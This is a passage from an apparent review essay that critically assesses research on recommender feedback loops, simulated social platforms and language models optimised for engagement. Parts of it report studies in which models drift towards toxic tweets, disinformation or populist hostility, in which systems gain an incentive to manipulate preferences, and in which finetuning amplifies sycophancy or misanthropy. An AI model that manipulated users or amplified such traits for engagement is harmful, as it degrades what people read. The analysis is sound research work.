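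Random recommendations do worst because harm in this model occurs only when people leave the platform's suggestions, and dull suggestions make them do so. This is nearly the reverse of the usual complaint about toxic feeds, so the results are of little use for understanding a platform that recommends hostile posts itself. The model also uses the ratings only to set people's starting tastes. Chee and colleagues chose how fast those tastes change and didn't test that speed on anyone.

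The long-run policy gets more clicks partly because it recommends films that users will come to like. Reducing harm this way is uncomfortable because it involves steering people's tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that systems trained for long-run results have an incentive to manipulate preferences. Training a system for short-run results doesn't solve the problem, because it can still shift preferences without being trained to. The paper instead recommends estimating the shifts a system would cause and explicitly avoiding the undesirable ones. This constraint could limit the loop gain, but somebody has to decide which changes in taste are undesirable.

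### Opinions with an anchor

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, study opinions instead of tastes. Each of their 500 simulated users has an opinion between −1 and 1 on a single topic, and each video has a fixed stance on the same scale. Users watch more of a video if it takes their side, especially if both they and the video are extreme. The more they watch, the further their opinion moves towards the video's stance. Each new opinion also includes part of the opinion they started with, which acts as an anchor.

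The formula is

next opinion = λ [w × video's stance + (1 − w) × current opinion] + (1 − λ) × original opinion

where w is the fraction of the video that the user watches and λ is her susceptibility to influence. Davidson and Ye set λ to 0.9. A user with a mild opinion of 0.2 who comes across a video with a stance of 1 will then watch 73% of it, and her opinion will jump to 0.73. If she sees nothing but such videos, she ends up at 0.92. With λ at 0.2, she would end up at only 0.34.

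One video is unlikely to do this to many people. The formula comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which has considerable empirical support as a description of how people influence one another, but that support doesn't extend to a susceptibility of 0.9 for someone scrolling through videos. Davidson and Ye repeated their simulations with a susceptibility of 0.2 and found similar patterns but much smaller effects, so the directions of their results are more informative than the sizes.

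Whether the population became more or less radical depended on its starting opinions. The ranker favoured videos that a user had liked and watched before, along with videos that were currently popular among all users. When it recommended only the highest-scoring videos, a mostly moderate population became about 69% more radical, measured by the average squared opinion. A population already split into two camps became slightly less radical under the same ranker.

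The percentage makes the change in the moderate population look larger than it was. Its average squared opinion rose from about 0.14 to 0.24, still below the divided population's starting value of about 0.27. Davidson and Ye ran each simulation for 1,000 rounds because opinions had mostly stopped moving by then. So their model supports premise 3 for moderate populations, but the anchor and the ends of the scale prevent the endless rise that premise 4 describes.

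Polarisation also depended on which videos were available. If the only videos had stances of −1 and 1, both populations became extremely polarised. Adding a single neutral video reversed this, because it went viral and drew most users towards the centre. Giving general popularity more weight than personal history had a similar effect.

This result depends heavily on the design of the model. Only one video could go viral at a time, except when there were only two videos, so the two camps couldn't each have their own viral video. Users also watched about half of any neutral video, whatever their own opinion. On a real platform, the most popular political video is often not the most neutral one, and a ranker that favoured popularity could spread it to people who would not otherwise have seen it. A fall in radical opinion also doesn't imply a fall in toxicity.

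### Creators who can lose their audience

All of these models take the available content as given, apart from the new items that arrive in some of the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier leave viewers' tastes fixed and let creators adapt. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much to use cheap tricks, such as offensive or sensational language. Both increase engagement, but viewers value quality and dislike the tricks. In one version of the model,

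engagement = quality + tricks

benefit to viewer = quality − tricks / tolerance + baseline

A viewer ignores any post whose benefit to her is below zero, which limits how many tricks a creator can use. Suppose her tolerance is 2 and the baseline is 1. A creator who invests nothing in quality can use up to 2 units of tricks before losing her, for an engagement of 2. A creator who adds 1 unit of quality can use up to 4 units of tricks, for an engagement of 5. At both limits, her benefit is zero. The higher-quality post is also more offensive, because its quality gives her a reason to put up with the offence.

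Immorlica and colleagues prove that, if all viewers are alike and their baseline benefit is positive, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations would. Under random recommendations, creators gain nothing from tricks, so they don't use them, and the viewer in the example keeps her baseline benefit of 1. When viewers differ in tolerance, either method can leave them better off.

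The model also has an implication for X's decision to publish its weights. Surprisingly, when viewers are identical, making a formula easier to game raises the quality of posts. Creators have to match their rivals' tricks in any case, so if tricks take less effort, they can put more effort into quality. But when tricks take no effort and the baseline is positive, creators use enough of them to reduce viewers' benefit to zero, so viewers gain nothing from the better quality.

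In this model, all creators choose their strategies at the same time, with no repeated rounds. The result is an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium is where a process of adaptation might stop, but the model doesn't show whether creators would reach it or how long they would take. If they did reach it, we would expect offensive content to rise for a while after a platform adopted engagement ranking and then level off.

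The limit on tricks depends on viewers' willingness to leave. The impulsive users described earlier would let creators use more tricks. Departures can also raise the limit for those who remain. Suppose half of a platform's users have a tolerance of 1 and half have a tolerance of 3, with a baseline of 1 and no investment in quality. Creators can use 1 unit of tricks without losing anyone. If the less tolerant half quits the platform for good, creators can use 3 units without losing anyone else. Offensive posts then reach fewer people but are more offensive. Immorlica and colleagues keep the set of users fixed, so their model doesn't include this effect.

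They do compare one prediction with survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, treating a tweet's anger as a trick and its number of likes as a measure of quality. The two are positively correlated, as the model predicts, but only weakly, at 0.13 in the engagement timeline and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are a poor measure of quality, and the same correlation would appear if people enjoyed angry tweets they agreed with, so the data do little to confirm that creators behave as the model assumes.

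### Several loops at once

Dean and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly modelled viewers and creators separately, and have used the models much more to predict or control effects than to monitor them on real systems. The separation matters because the loop gains from viewers and creators can add up. Suppose an extra point of harm in one round leads to 0.6 extra points in the next because viewers' tastes have changed, and another 0.6 because creators have copied what did well. Either effect alone would die out, but together they give a loop gain of 1.2, and harm grows. An experiment that changed the feeds of a few thousand viewers would detect only the effect of changing tastes.

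## What simulated platforms show

The models in the last section track one or two quantities, such as a user's taste or the harmful share of a pool, while a simulation tracks many more. Researchers write a program with hundreds or thousands of artificial users, let a working ranking algorithm choose what those users see, retrain the algorithm on what the users do, and repeat. They can then rerun the same simulated period with a different ranker, or with none, which is impossible on a live platform.

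### What goes into a simulation

In a simulation, the researcher has to decide how users choose, which items exist, which algorithm ranks them, how often it retrains, and what to measure after each round. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) provides software that lets researchers swap these parts without building everything from scratch.

The user model is the hardest part to get right because it takes the place of people. Suppose a researcher simulates 24 monthly rounds with users who at first click on 5% of the toxic posts they see. The rate rises to 8% if she assumes that users become 2% more likely to click each round, but falls to 3% if she assumes that they tire of insults and become 2% less likely to click. This assumption determines whether the simulated platform gets worse, but the browser experiment described earlier was far too small to detect a change of 2% a month.

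Lucherini and her co-authors also surveyed 15 earlier simulations. Five were mainly about filter bubbles, in which a system shows people more and more of what they already consume. Three were about bias towards popular items, and the rest covered subjects such as virality, misinformation and polarisation. None was mainly about toxicity. Most simulations also left out how creators adapt.

### One run, month by month

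Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated an online shop using purchase histories that Amazon customers had volunteered for research. They kept 2,191 customers and treated 1,561 product categories as the items. They used six months of real purchases to train the ranker and set up the user model, then simulated every purchase after that.

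Each simulated customer buys on the same days as the real customer did, and buys the same number of items. For each purchase, there is a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, that she picks from a list of 20 recommendations, usually choosing one with a high score. Otherwise she chooses for herself from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are her own past favourites and 20% are new to her. At the end of each month, the researchers retrain the ranker on recent purchases and the next round begins. Each run lasts 24 rounds.

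In the run with a ranker called LightGCN and an adoption rate of 100%, the recommendations create a feedback loop. In the first month, LightGCN recommends only the 20 best-selling categories, so every purchase goes to one of them. Those categories are further ahead in the new logs than before, and the retrained ranker recommends them again. Over two simulated years, the categories ranked 21st and below sell nothing. LightGCN gets no data during the simulation on whether customers would have bought from those categories, because it never recommends them.

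The same customers behaved very differently with another ranker, NeuMF. Raising the adoption rate from zero to 100% increased the average overlap between two customers' purchases by 110% under LightGCN but reduced it by 33% under NeuMF. At an adoption rate of 80%, the overlap grew month after month under LightGCN and stayed flat under NeuMF. So retraining on engagement doesn't by itself make everyone's behaviour converge, and whether it does can depend on the algorithm.

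Barlacchi and his co-authors also measured how unevenly each customer spread her purchases, using the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if she buys everything equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all her purchases are of one item. At the end of the two years, customers who more often followed recommendations had coefficients 11% to 35% lower, depending on the ranker. The researchers concluded that the feedback loop makes individual purchases more diverse.

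### Growth without a recommender

That conclusion comes from comparing different runs at the same moment, so it doesn't show how any one run changed over time. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) looked at every month and found a different pattern. It used eight rankers, a smaller set of Amazon customers and 366 listeners from the music site Last.fm. Each run again lasted 24 monthly rounds, with adoption rates from zero to 100%.

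| Outcome | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity at the end, as adoption rises | Little change or slightly higher | Clearly higher |
| Individual diversity over the 24 months | Falls steadily | Falls, then levels off |
| Concentration of all purchases or plays over the 24 months | Rises, then slows | Rises, then slows |
| Similarity between users over the 24 months | Rises, then slows | Almost flat |

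Individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate, so the researchers call the apparent gain from recommendations illusory. They attribute the fall to the feedback loop between users and recommender. But they also tested an adoption rate of zero, at which nobody takes a recommendation, and this amounts to a control run. The decline was similar with and without the recommender, so excess growth was close to zero.

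One likely reason is the rule for choices that customers make themselves. Leaving out a term that is the same for every item, and so can't affect the choice, the rule is

appeal of an item = concentration of her purchases × log(1 + the item's total sales) + bonus for rarity + random noise

where the concentration is her own Gini coefficient. Ignore the bonus and the noise, and set the rule's randomness parameter to 1. A customer with a concentration of 0.3 is then about four times as likely to choose a category with 1,000 sales as one with 10. At 0.5, she is more than nine times as likely. Buying the same things repeatedly therefore draws her towards bestsellers, which can concentrate her purchases further. The researchers wrote this loop into the user model, and it runs whether or not anybody recommends anything.

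It can't explain the runs with full adoption, because customers in those runs never choose for themselves. The measure may explain both. The coefficient is defined over a customer's whole history. Suppose half of a woman's purchases are coffee and the rest are split equally among five other categories. When she has bought each category once, her coefficient is 0. After 50 purchases of coffee and 10 of each of the others, it is 0.33, though her habits haven't changed. A researcher who added up toxic posts over a user's whole history could likewise mistake a longer history for a change in habits.

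The results for total demand are better evidence of a feedback loop. On Amazon, concentration rose faster at first in runs with more adoption, so the ranker did add to concentration there. With one ranker, the Gini coefficient for total sales ended at 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and at 0.95 if everybody did. The rise slowed later in the runs, and the researchers describe the system as approaching saturation. This pattern fits premise 3, that each round starts from a higher level, but counts against premise 4, that nothing stops the rise.

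### Users who pick at random

A simpler user model can make it easier to tell what the ranker contributes. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) gave each simulated user 30 recommendations per round. The user picked one at random and rated it, usually close to 4 out of 5. The researchers then retrained the ranker and repeated the process for about 50 rounds, using eight personalised algorithms and four datasets on films, music and product reviews.

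The items that the algorithms recommended became popular much faster than they would have under random recommendations. On one dataset, with 8,485 users and 8,462 items, random recommendations would have given each item about one new rating per round. This is only weak evidence of a loop, because a biased ranker that never retrained would also keep adding ratings to the same items. The number of different items recommended in each round is more informative, since it doesn't accumulate. It fell over time for several algorithms, including some of the most accurate. The simulated users have no tastes that could change, so the narrowing must come from retraining.

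The simulated users also have to choose something from the list every round and rate it highly, so the ranker always gets positive feedback, whatever it showed. On a real platform, people can scroll past a post or report it, which would weaken the feedback loop.

Holzleitner and colleagues also tested whether re-ranking the lists to favour less popular items keeps working as the system retrains. On a dense set of film ratings, it reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation, provided they gave it a high weight. On sparse data it sometimes did little. Demoting toxic posts may not have as lasting an effect, because people can disguise their insults to avoid demotion, a problem that doesn't arise with films.

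These three simulations show that retraining can concentrate attention on what is already popular. None of them measures toxicity, and their data on shopping, films and music would hardly allow it. This concentration would make a feed more toxic only if toxic posts were already popular. If they started out unpopular, retraining would make them less visible.

### Users that can write

Measuring toxicity in a simulation requires users who write. In newer simulations, each user is an agent, a language model instructed to behave like a particular person. A classifier can score the text these agents write, but the simulations described below don't include a ranker that repeatedly retrains on engagement. They can therefore test how toxicity arises among agents, but not how repeated retraining affects it.

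The largest example is Chirper.ai, a site whose accounts are run by AI. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* covers 7 million posts by about 32,000 of these accounts between April 2023 and May 2024, and 31% of the accounts posted something toxic at least once. Of those accounts, 80% got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones.

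A ranker that predicts engagement could identify that minority and promote its toxic posts. However, the study counts views as engagement, along with likes and comments, so some toxic posts may have scored well because more Chirpers saw them rather than because the Chirpers who saw them were more interested.

The similarity between posts by Chirpers that followed each other also rose about sixfold in a year. This could mean that what agents read changes what they write, as premise 3 requires, or that all Chirpers drifted towards the same style. The study gives some reason to suspect a shared drift, because their posts became easier for a detector to recognise as AI-generated. The main toxicity results pool the whole period, so they don't show whether Chirpers became more toxic.

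Agents' toxicity depends heavily on their prompts. Chirpers were 43% less willing to reshare their old toxic posts when the researchers asked them to consider the harm a post might do. In *Generative Exaggeration* (2025), which modelled agents on real users of X, agents given a user's recent posts wrote more toxic replies than agents given only a few political cues. If the extra information makes agents more toxic than the users they imitate, adding it doesn't necessarily make a simulation more accurate.

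In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform where agents could post, repost and follow one another, with no ranker trained on engagement. The agents still formed partisan echo chambers, and a few accounts got most of the attention. If people behave the same way, removing engagement ranking wouldn't be enough to prevent these problems.

But a simulation without a ranker may still be influenced by one. Language models learn partly from text that people wrote on social networks, many of which rank posts by engagement. An agent may repost angry messages because real users learned to do so on those networks. The simulation would then show that such habits can survive without a ranker, but not that they would have developed without one.

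### A comparison with a real forum

Researchers can check some of this by simulating a forum that has records to compare against. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, recreated the technology section of Voat, a site similar to Reddit. They ran the 30-day simulation 30 times and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods on Voat.

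Safety training makes most commercial language models too polite and agreeable to simulate toxic behaviour, so the simulation used an uncensored model, Dolphin Mistral 24B. The feed ranked recent posts by their total reactions, counting a dislike as much as a like. Every agent saw the same feed, and the ranking involved no training.

| Measure | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts in 30 days | 593 | 569 |
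| Comments in 30 days | 904 | 733 |
| Average toxicity score, all text | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Average toxicity score, opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Average toxicity score, comments | 0.161 | about 0.20 |
| Opening posts by the most active 1% of users | 5% | 30% |

The number of opening posts was close to Voat's, though the researchers had set the agents' activity levels using other Voat data. Average toxicity was 20% too high, a figure that combines two larger errors in opposite directions. The agents' opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, while their comments were too mild. People on Voat tended to share a link politely and then quarrel in the comments, whereas the agents were often rude in their opening posts.

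This affects conclusions about ranking because rankers usually order opening posts. If a simulation has too many toxic ones, an engagement ranker has more toxic material to promote than it would on the real site. The last row of the table suggests a bias in the opposite direction, because a small number of prolific users dominated Voat and the simulation largely lacked them. If extreme users write much of the toxic content on real platforms, as Brady argues, the simulation is missing the users most responsible for it.

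Tomašević and colleagues built much of the toxicity into the agents. They gave each agent a fixed level of toxicity, with 5% set to "moderately" toxic, and the agents with higher levels wrote more toxic text in all 30 runs. In a shorter experiment, giving the agents neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47%.

The simulation's design nearly rules out toxicity growing because agents' attitudes harden. The agents have no memory of their own, although the server tracks their changing interests and shows them part of the thread they are replying to. Receiving insults doesn't change an agent's toxicity setting. Within threads, toxicity didn't increase with depth once the researchers allowed for the difference between opening posts and comments. This is weak evidence that real arguments don't become more toxic as they continue, because people might escalate where these agents don't.

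Even a perfect match with these averages would validate only the amount of toxicity in a typical month. To support a claim about growth, the researcher would have to run the simulation forward from an early period and check whether toxicity rose or fell as it did on the real forum.

### When the layout of a prompt changes the result

A simulation can also resemble a real platform for the wrong reasons. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this by changing details that shouldn't matter. In one experiment, two agents repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Agents running on GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plainly worded persona, but only 23.0% of the time when the researchers rewrote the same persona as a fuller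 description.

Interaction between the agents made the difference larger. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the new wording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, it changed the rate by 75 points. Each betrayal can provoke another, as harm can build up in a feedback loop. Two other model families also became more sensitive to the wording when they played against themselves, but DeepSeek became less sensitive. Adding rounds of interaction therefore doesn't reliably average out small errors in the instructions.

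In a second experiment, which was closer to social media, one hundred agents with fixed opinions read, reposted and answered one another's posts for 15 rounds. Ye and co-authors measured this behaviour with a correlation that is higher when agents interact more with others of similar opinion. Rewriting the personas from bullet points into prose lowered the correlation by 0.194 for GPT-5.2, but made almost no difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing the number of recommended posts shifted it by at most 0.015 for any of the four models.

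For GPT-5.2, then, the layout of the personas mattered far more than the size of the feed. The experiment didn't change the ranking rule, which might have had a larger effect, and it didn't measure toxicity. But a researcher who finds that a new ranker makes agents 10% ruder should first check how much reformatting the personas changes their rudeness. Many researchers seem to skip even basic checks. According to reviews that Tomašević and colleagues cite, nearly all studies of this type report a single run.

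### Isolating a mechanism

People who build simulations can reasonably reply that they aren't trying to forecast what will happen on a platform. Barlacchi and colleagues value simulations for isolating mechanisms and for testing what would have happened under other conditions. Tomašević and his co-authors describe their agents as tools for studying interaction, not as models of human thought. On this view, a simulation can be useful even if its simulated users are crude.

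The reply works best for the simulation with random choices. Its users are unrealistic, but this makes the result informative. They have no tastes, so changing tastes can't explain why the recommendations narrowed. The reply is less convincing when the user model contains its own loop, because the simulation then no longer isolates the mechanism. It is weakest for language-model agents, since nobody wrote the rule that makes them rude or can switch it off separately.

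Studying a mechanism in isolation also doesn't show how large its effect would be on a real platform. Retraining could increase toxicity but have less effect than users muting people they dislike. To estimate the effect of retraining, a researcher could give posts toxicity scores, take users' reactions from field experiments such as the one with the browser extension, and let creators copy what does well. She could then retrain one ranker on engagement for many rounds and another on randomly chosen posts, varying the uncertain reactions across the range consistent with the experiments. If toxicity rose in only part of that range, she would at least know which reaction to measure next.

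## Language models that rewrite content for engagement

Creators usually have to wait days to see what does well before they can copy it, but a language model can shorten the wait. Someone can ask a model to make a dull tweet about a council meeting more engaging, repeat the request with each new draft, and have ten drafts within a minute. If each draft is slightly ruder than the last, toxicity can build up before the tweet reaches a ranker or a reader. A company can also retrain the model on whatever its audience preferred.

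### Rewriting the same tweet

The tweet experiment in *LCO* builds on work by Alexander Pan and his colleagues, who reported in 2024 that GPT-4's tweets became more toxic as it revised them for engagement. The model writes a tweet on a given topic and then repeatedly revises it to be more engaging. It gets no likes or replies, so it relies on its own predictions of what people engage with.

A series of small rewrites could make a text far more hostile. In an invented example, "The council votes on the bike lane tonight" becomes "Why is the council ignoring everyone who cycles?" and then "The council doesn't care if your kids get home alive."

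The table gives each model's TGR, the share of trajectories in which toxicity tended to rise, even if only slightly. If toxicity fluctuated randomly, the TGR would be about 50%.

| Safety method | GPT-3.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 68.8% | 76.0% | 85.0% |
| Self-check | 58.8% | 60.0% | 74.5% | 57.9% |
| Safety-first instruction | 42.1% | 35.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
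| Constraint method | 46.2% | 42.9% | 36.7% | 52.6% |

In the self-check, the model judges whether each tweet is harmful and replaces it if so. The safety-first instruction tells the model to put safety above the task. *LCO* proposes the constraint method.

Without a safety method, toxicity tended to rise in more than half of the trajectories for every model, though only just for GPT-3.5. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026, which may have had better safety training. GPT-3.5, the least capable of the four, has the lowest TGR, so greater capability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. But four models, one apparently tested on only 20 trajectories, are too little evidence to establish a pattern either way.

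In another version of the experiment, four copies of a model each write a tweet, a judge (GPT-3.5) picks the most engaging one by comparing them in pairs, and all four copies rewrite the winner in the next round. There are normally ten rounds. If selecting for engagement makes tweets more toxic, toxicity should rise more often here than when a model works alone.

Competition did not raise the TGR. GPT-4's TGR was 68.9% with competition and 76.0% alone, and GPT-3.5's was exactly 50% with competition and 54.5% alone. *LCO* presents the GPT-4 result as evidence that competition strongly reinforces harm, but the comparison with a single model doesn't support this. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that picking the most engaging tweet adds to the toxicity already caused by the instruction to be engaging.

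### What the safety methods change

With the constraint method, GPT-4's TGR fell from 76.0% to 36.7%. This is a drop of 39 percentage points, or 52% of the original figure, though *LCO* describes it in the abstract as a 39% reduction.

The safety-first instruction reduced TGR more than the constraint method did on GPT-3.5 and Qwen, although the paper also claims that the constraint method consistently reduces it more than the alternatives. The gap is small on both models. Qwen's percentages would fit 7 rising trajectories out of 20 with the instruction and 9 out of 21 with the constraint method, so neither is clearly better there. But the instruction only adds text to the prompt. In a related experiment with AI agents that use software tools, the constraint method needed an average of 34.5 model calls per task at the setting used for tweets, compared with 4.6 without it. The extra calls seem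 worthwhile mainly on GPT-4, where the instruction alone left TGR at 70.0%.

In the constraint method, the model first writes a few safety rules for the task. In each round, it writes five candidate tweets, and the Perspective classifier scores their toxicity. The model then makes four more by combining mild tweets and rewriting toxic ones, and GPT-4o chooses one of the nine.

Perspective also supplies the scores used to calculate TGR. This is a weakness, because tweets filtered with a classifier will tend to score well on that classifier, even if they are still rude in ways it misses. Scoring the final tweets with a different classifier would have been a better test.

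This overlap probably explains little of the improvement. With the safety rules alone, and no candidates for Perspective to score, GPT-4's TGR was 41.7%, close to the full method's 36.7%. It was 60.5% with the candidates and the classifier but no rules. The classifier step alone did not help GPT-3.5, whose TGR was 55.7%. The rules themselves may matter a good deal, since GPT-3.5's TGR was 36.4% with rules written by Llama and 52.4% with rules written by Qwen.

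According to *LCO*, GPT-4o picks the tweet that best balances safety and effectiveness, but the published prompt only instructs it to pick the safest text. The prompts for combining and rewriting candidates don't mention engagement either. The constraint method may therefore reduce toxicity partly by putting less emphasis on engagement. But GPT-3.5's engagement ratings for GPT-4's tweets kept rising under the method, which is evidence against this explanation if those ratings are reliable.

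The self-check hardly changed GPT-4's TGR, possibly because the tweets became ruder without becoming rude enough for GPT-4 to call them harmful. A check that passes or fails each draft separately can miss a slow rise in toxicity that stays below its threshold. If that happened here, GPT-4's tweets may have stayed fairly mild throughout, but we can't tell from TGR.

### Rewriting without an engagement goal

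*LCO* has no control run. The nearest substitute is the telephone game experiment by Perez and colleagues, in which models rewrote texts without optimising them for engagement and toxicity soon fell to near zero.

We can't attribute the whole difference between these results to the engagement instruction, because the starting texts were so different. Perez and colleagues deliberately chose human texts with a wide range of toxicity, so some of them could become much less toxic. In the tweet experiment, the model writes the first tweet itself, and that tweet is probably mild already. If so, plain rewriting would leave its toxicity fluctuating around the same low level, and TGR would be near 50%. Compared with that baseline, GPT-4's 76% and Llama's 85% look like effects of the instruction, while GPT-3.5's 54.5% is too close to 50% to be much evidence by itself.

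In the telephone game, Perez and colleagues found that texts moved more strongly towards an attractor when the instructions were more open-ended. An instruction to make a tweet more engaging is quite open-ended, so it may have a strong attractor of its own, at a higher level of toxicity than plain rewriting. If so, toxicity would rise over the first few drafts and then level off.

TGR can't distinguish this from a steady climb. The shape could also differ between models, since Perez and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can move an attractor or change its strength.

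### Training on what simulated readers like

El and Zou trained their models on an audience's choices, whereas the model in the tweet experiment never changes. Each model wrote two posts about each of 1,024 news articles, with instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. Twenty readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini commented on the two posts and chose which one to like. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning posts. The other also taught it to predict the readers' comments.

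Each simulated reader had a short biography, and the two printed as examples describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Because these readers were unusual, El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country.

The table shows the results for social media posts. Engagement is again the trained model's win rate above 50%, in percentage points.

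| Readers | Model | Trained on | Engagement | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Winning posts | +5.4 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Posts and comments | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Biographies | Llama | Winning posts | +2.8 | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Biographies | Llama | Posts and comments | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Winning posts | +2.4 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
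| Demographics | Qwen | Posts and comments | +5.7 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Demographics | Llama | Winning posts | +5.1 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Demographics | Llama | Posts and comments | +5.8 | 5.9% | 5.7% |

Engagement rose in all eight cases, but disinformation rose in only three, all of them with Qwen. The headline 188.6% increase in disinformation is the largest of the three. Llama's posts became more engaging and contained less disinformation, although one of the falls was tiny. So optimising for these readers doesn't necessarily increase disinformation.

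The starting rates give a rough idea of how much these figures vary by chance. The choice of readers shouldn't affect an untrained model's posts, yet Qwen's starting rate was 1.7% in one version of the experiment and 2.7% in the other, and Llama's was 7.8% and 5.9%. Qwen's three increases are at least twice as large as the gap between its starting rates. Llama's decreases are mostly smaller than the gap between its starting rates, so they may be noise.

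The abstract also reports a 16.3% increase in posts that encourage harmful behaviour. If each test article produced one post, the number of such posts rose from about 16 to 19. With the demographic readers, such posts became less common in three of the four cases.

El and Zou also use "disinformation" in an unusual sense. They had GPT-4o check whether a post contained any number that wasn't explicitly in the article. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80. That is a serious error, but nothing suggests an intent to deceive. The check would also flag a post that correctly worked out a footballer's age from his date of birth, but would miss one that blamed the wrong group for the bombing.

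The simulated readers saw only the posts, so they couldn't check numbers against an article. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers could recognise and penalise fabrications. They tested one trained model's sales pitches on people, who preferred them 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation, but they didn't test the social media posts this way.

The most consistent result was in the election messages, where populist phrases such as "take back" became more common in all eight cases, by 6% to 25% of their starting rate. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained models had him denouncing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. Toxicity wasn't among the harms measured, but this language is hostile to an out-group, and it is the paper's best evidence that training on an audience's choices can make writing more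 hostile.

All of these results come from a single round of training, so they don't show how quickly disinformation would increase over further rounds. If every round added as many percentage points of disinformation to Qwen's posts as the first, the rate would reach 33% after ten rounds. If every round nearly tripled the rate, as the first did, every post would contain disinformation after four rounds. If the first round had already produced most of the possible increase, the rate would stay near 5%.

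### Training a model on its own output

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, trained models over many rounds without asking them to write for engagement. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They first gave each model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, by training it on a small set of examples. In each later round, they trained a model, usually a fresh copy of the original, on text written by the previous round's model.

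Another language model scored each generation from 1 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score rose at least 15 points above that of the first trained model. When the models wrote documents, this happened in 12 of 270 runs. Most traits stayed about the same or faded.

The few increases were also sensitive to small changes when the models wrote chat answers. Superstitious optimism grew in a run with 24 starting examples but nearly disappeared with 26. Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown ten times each, changing only the random numbers used in sampling and training. Sycophancy grew in five of its ten repeats, and superstitious optimism grew in none. When they also retrained the starting model, neither trait grew in any repeat.

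These runs are a rough control for retraining, as the telephone game is for rewriting. They suggest that a model doesn't usually become more extreme just because it is repeatedly trained on its own output. None of the seven traits is toxicity, but some of the resulting text is toxic. In one of the rare increases, a model trained on a trait called misalignment eventually generated the sentence "You're just a waste of space".

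Traits did grow reliably under direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, shifting it towards one and away from the other. In their main version of this experiment, Roe and colleagues labelled the latest model's answer as the better one and the original model's as the worse one. They also continued from the latest model in each round instead of starting again from the original. Traits then grew under a wide range of settings, and in some runs they became extreme. Most of this growth disappeared when every round started from the original model.

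The difference makes sense because training a model to imitate the previous generation doesn't push it beyond that generation, and the copy usually loses some of what it copies. Preference pairs push the model further from the original in every round, starting from where the last round ended.

Engagement data would have this effect on toxicity only if people kept preferring the ruder of two answers, however rude both had become. Roe and colleagues built this preference into the training without asking people what they preferred. In the experiments on hiding and showing toxic posts, people clicked more on toxic posts but didn't reliably like them more. Training on clicks might therefore make a model more toxic even if training on likes would not.

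Growth in a trait also made the writing worse. Sentences became very short after four rounds of preference training, and one of the optimistic models ended up replying almost entirely in emojis. If real readers lost interest in such text, engagement would fall, and the pressure towards the trait would weaken or reverse. The experiment had no readers who could lose interest, so it may overstate how far a trait would grow in practice.

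### Fifteen versions of a chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a language model for engagement with real users. The model writes the replies of the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight more followed by the spring of 2025. Meta's engineers repeatedly released a model, recorded how people responded and used the results to train the next one. But the chatbot isn't a recommender system, because it writes its replies instead of choosing them from a pool of posts.

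Most of the training signal came from annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and training then moved the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly. Meta tested each new version for seven days on a random group of users.

The table shows how much engagement changed relative to the version already in use. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the chatbot, and depth is how much they used it if they used it at all. Brackets mark changes that are not statistically significant.

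| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | (−0.4%) | (+3.5%) |
| 9 | +1.7% | (+1.4%) |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | (+0.05%) | −2.9% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | (+0.4%) | +5.0% |

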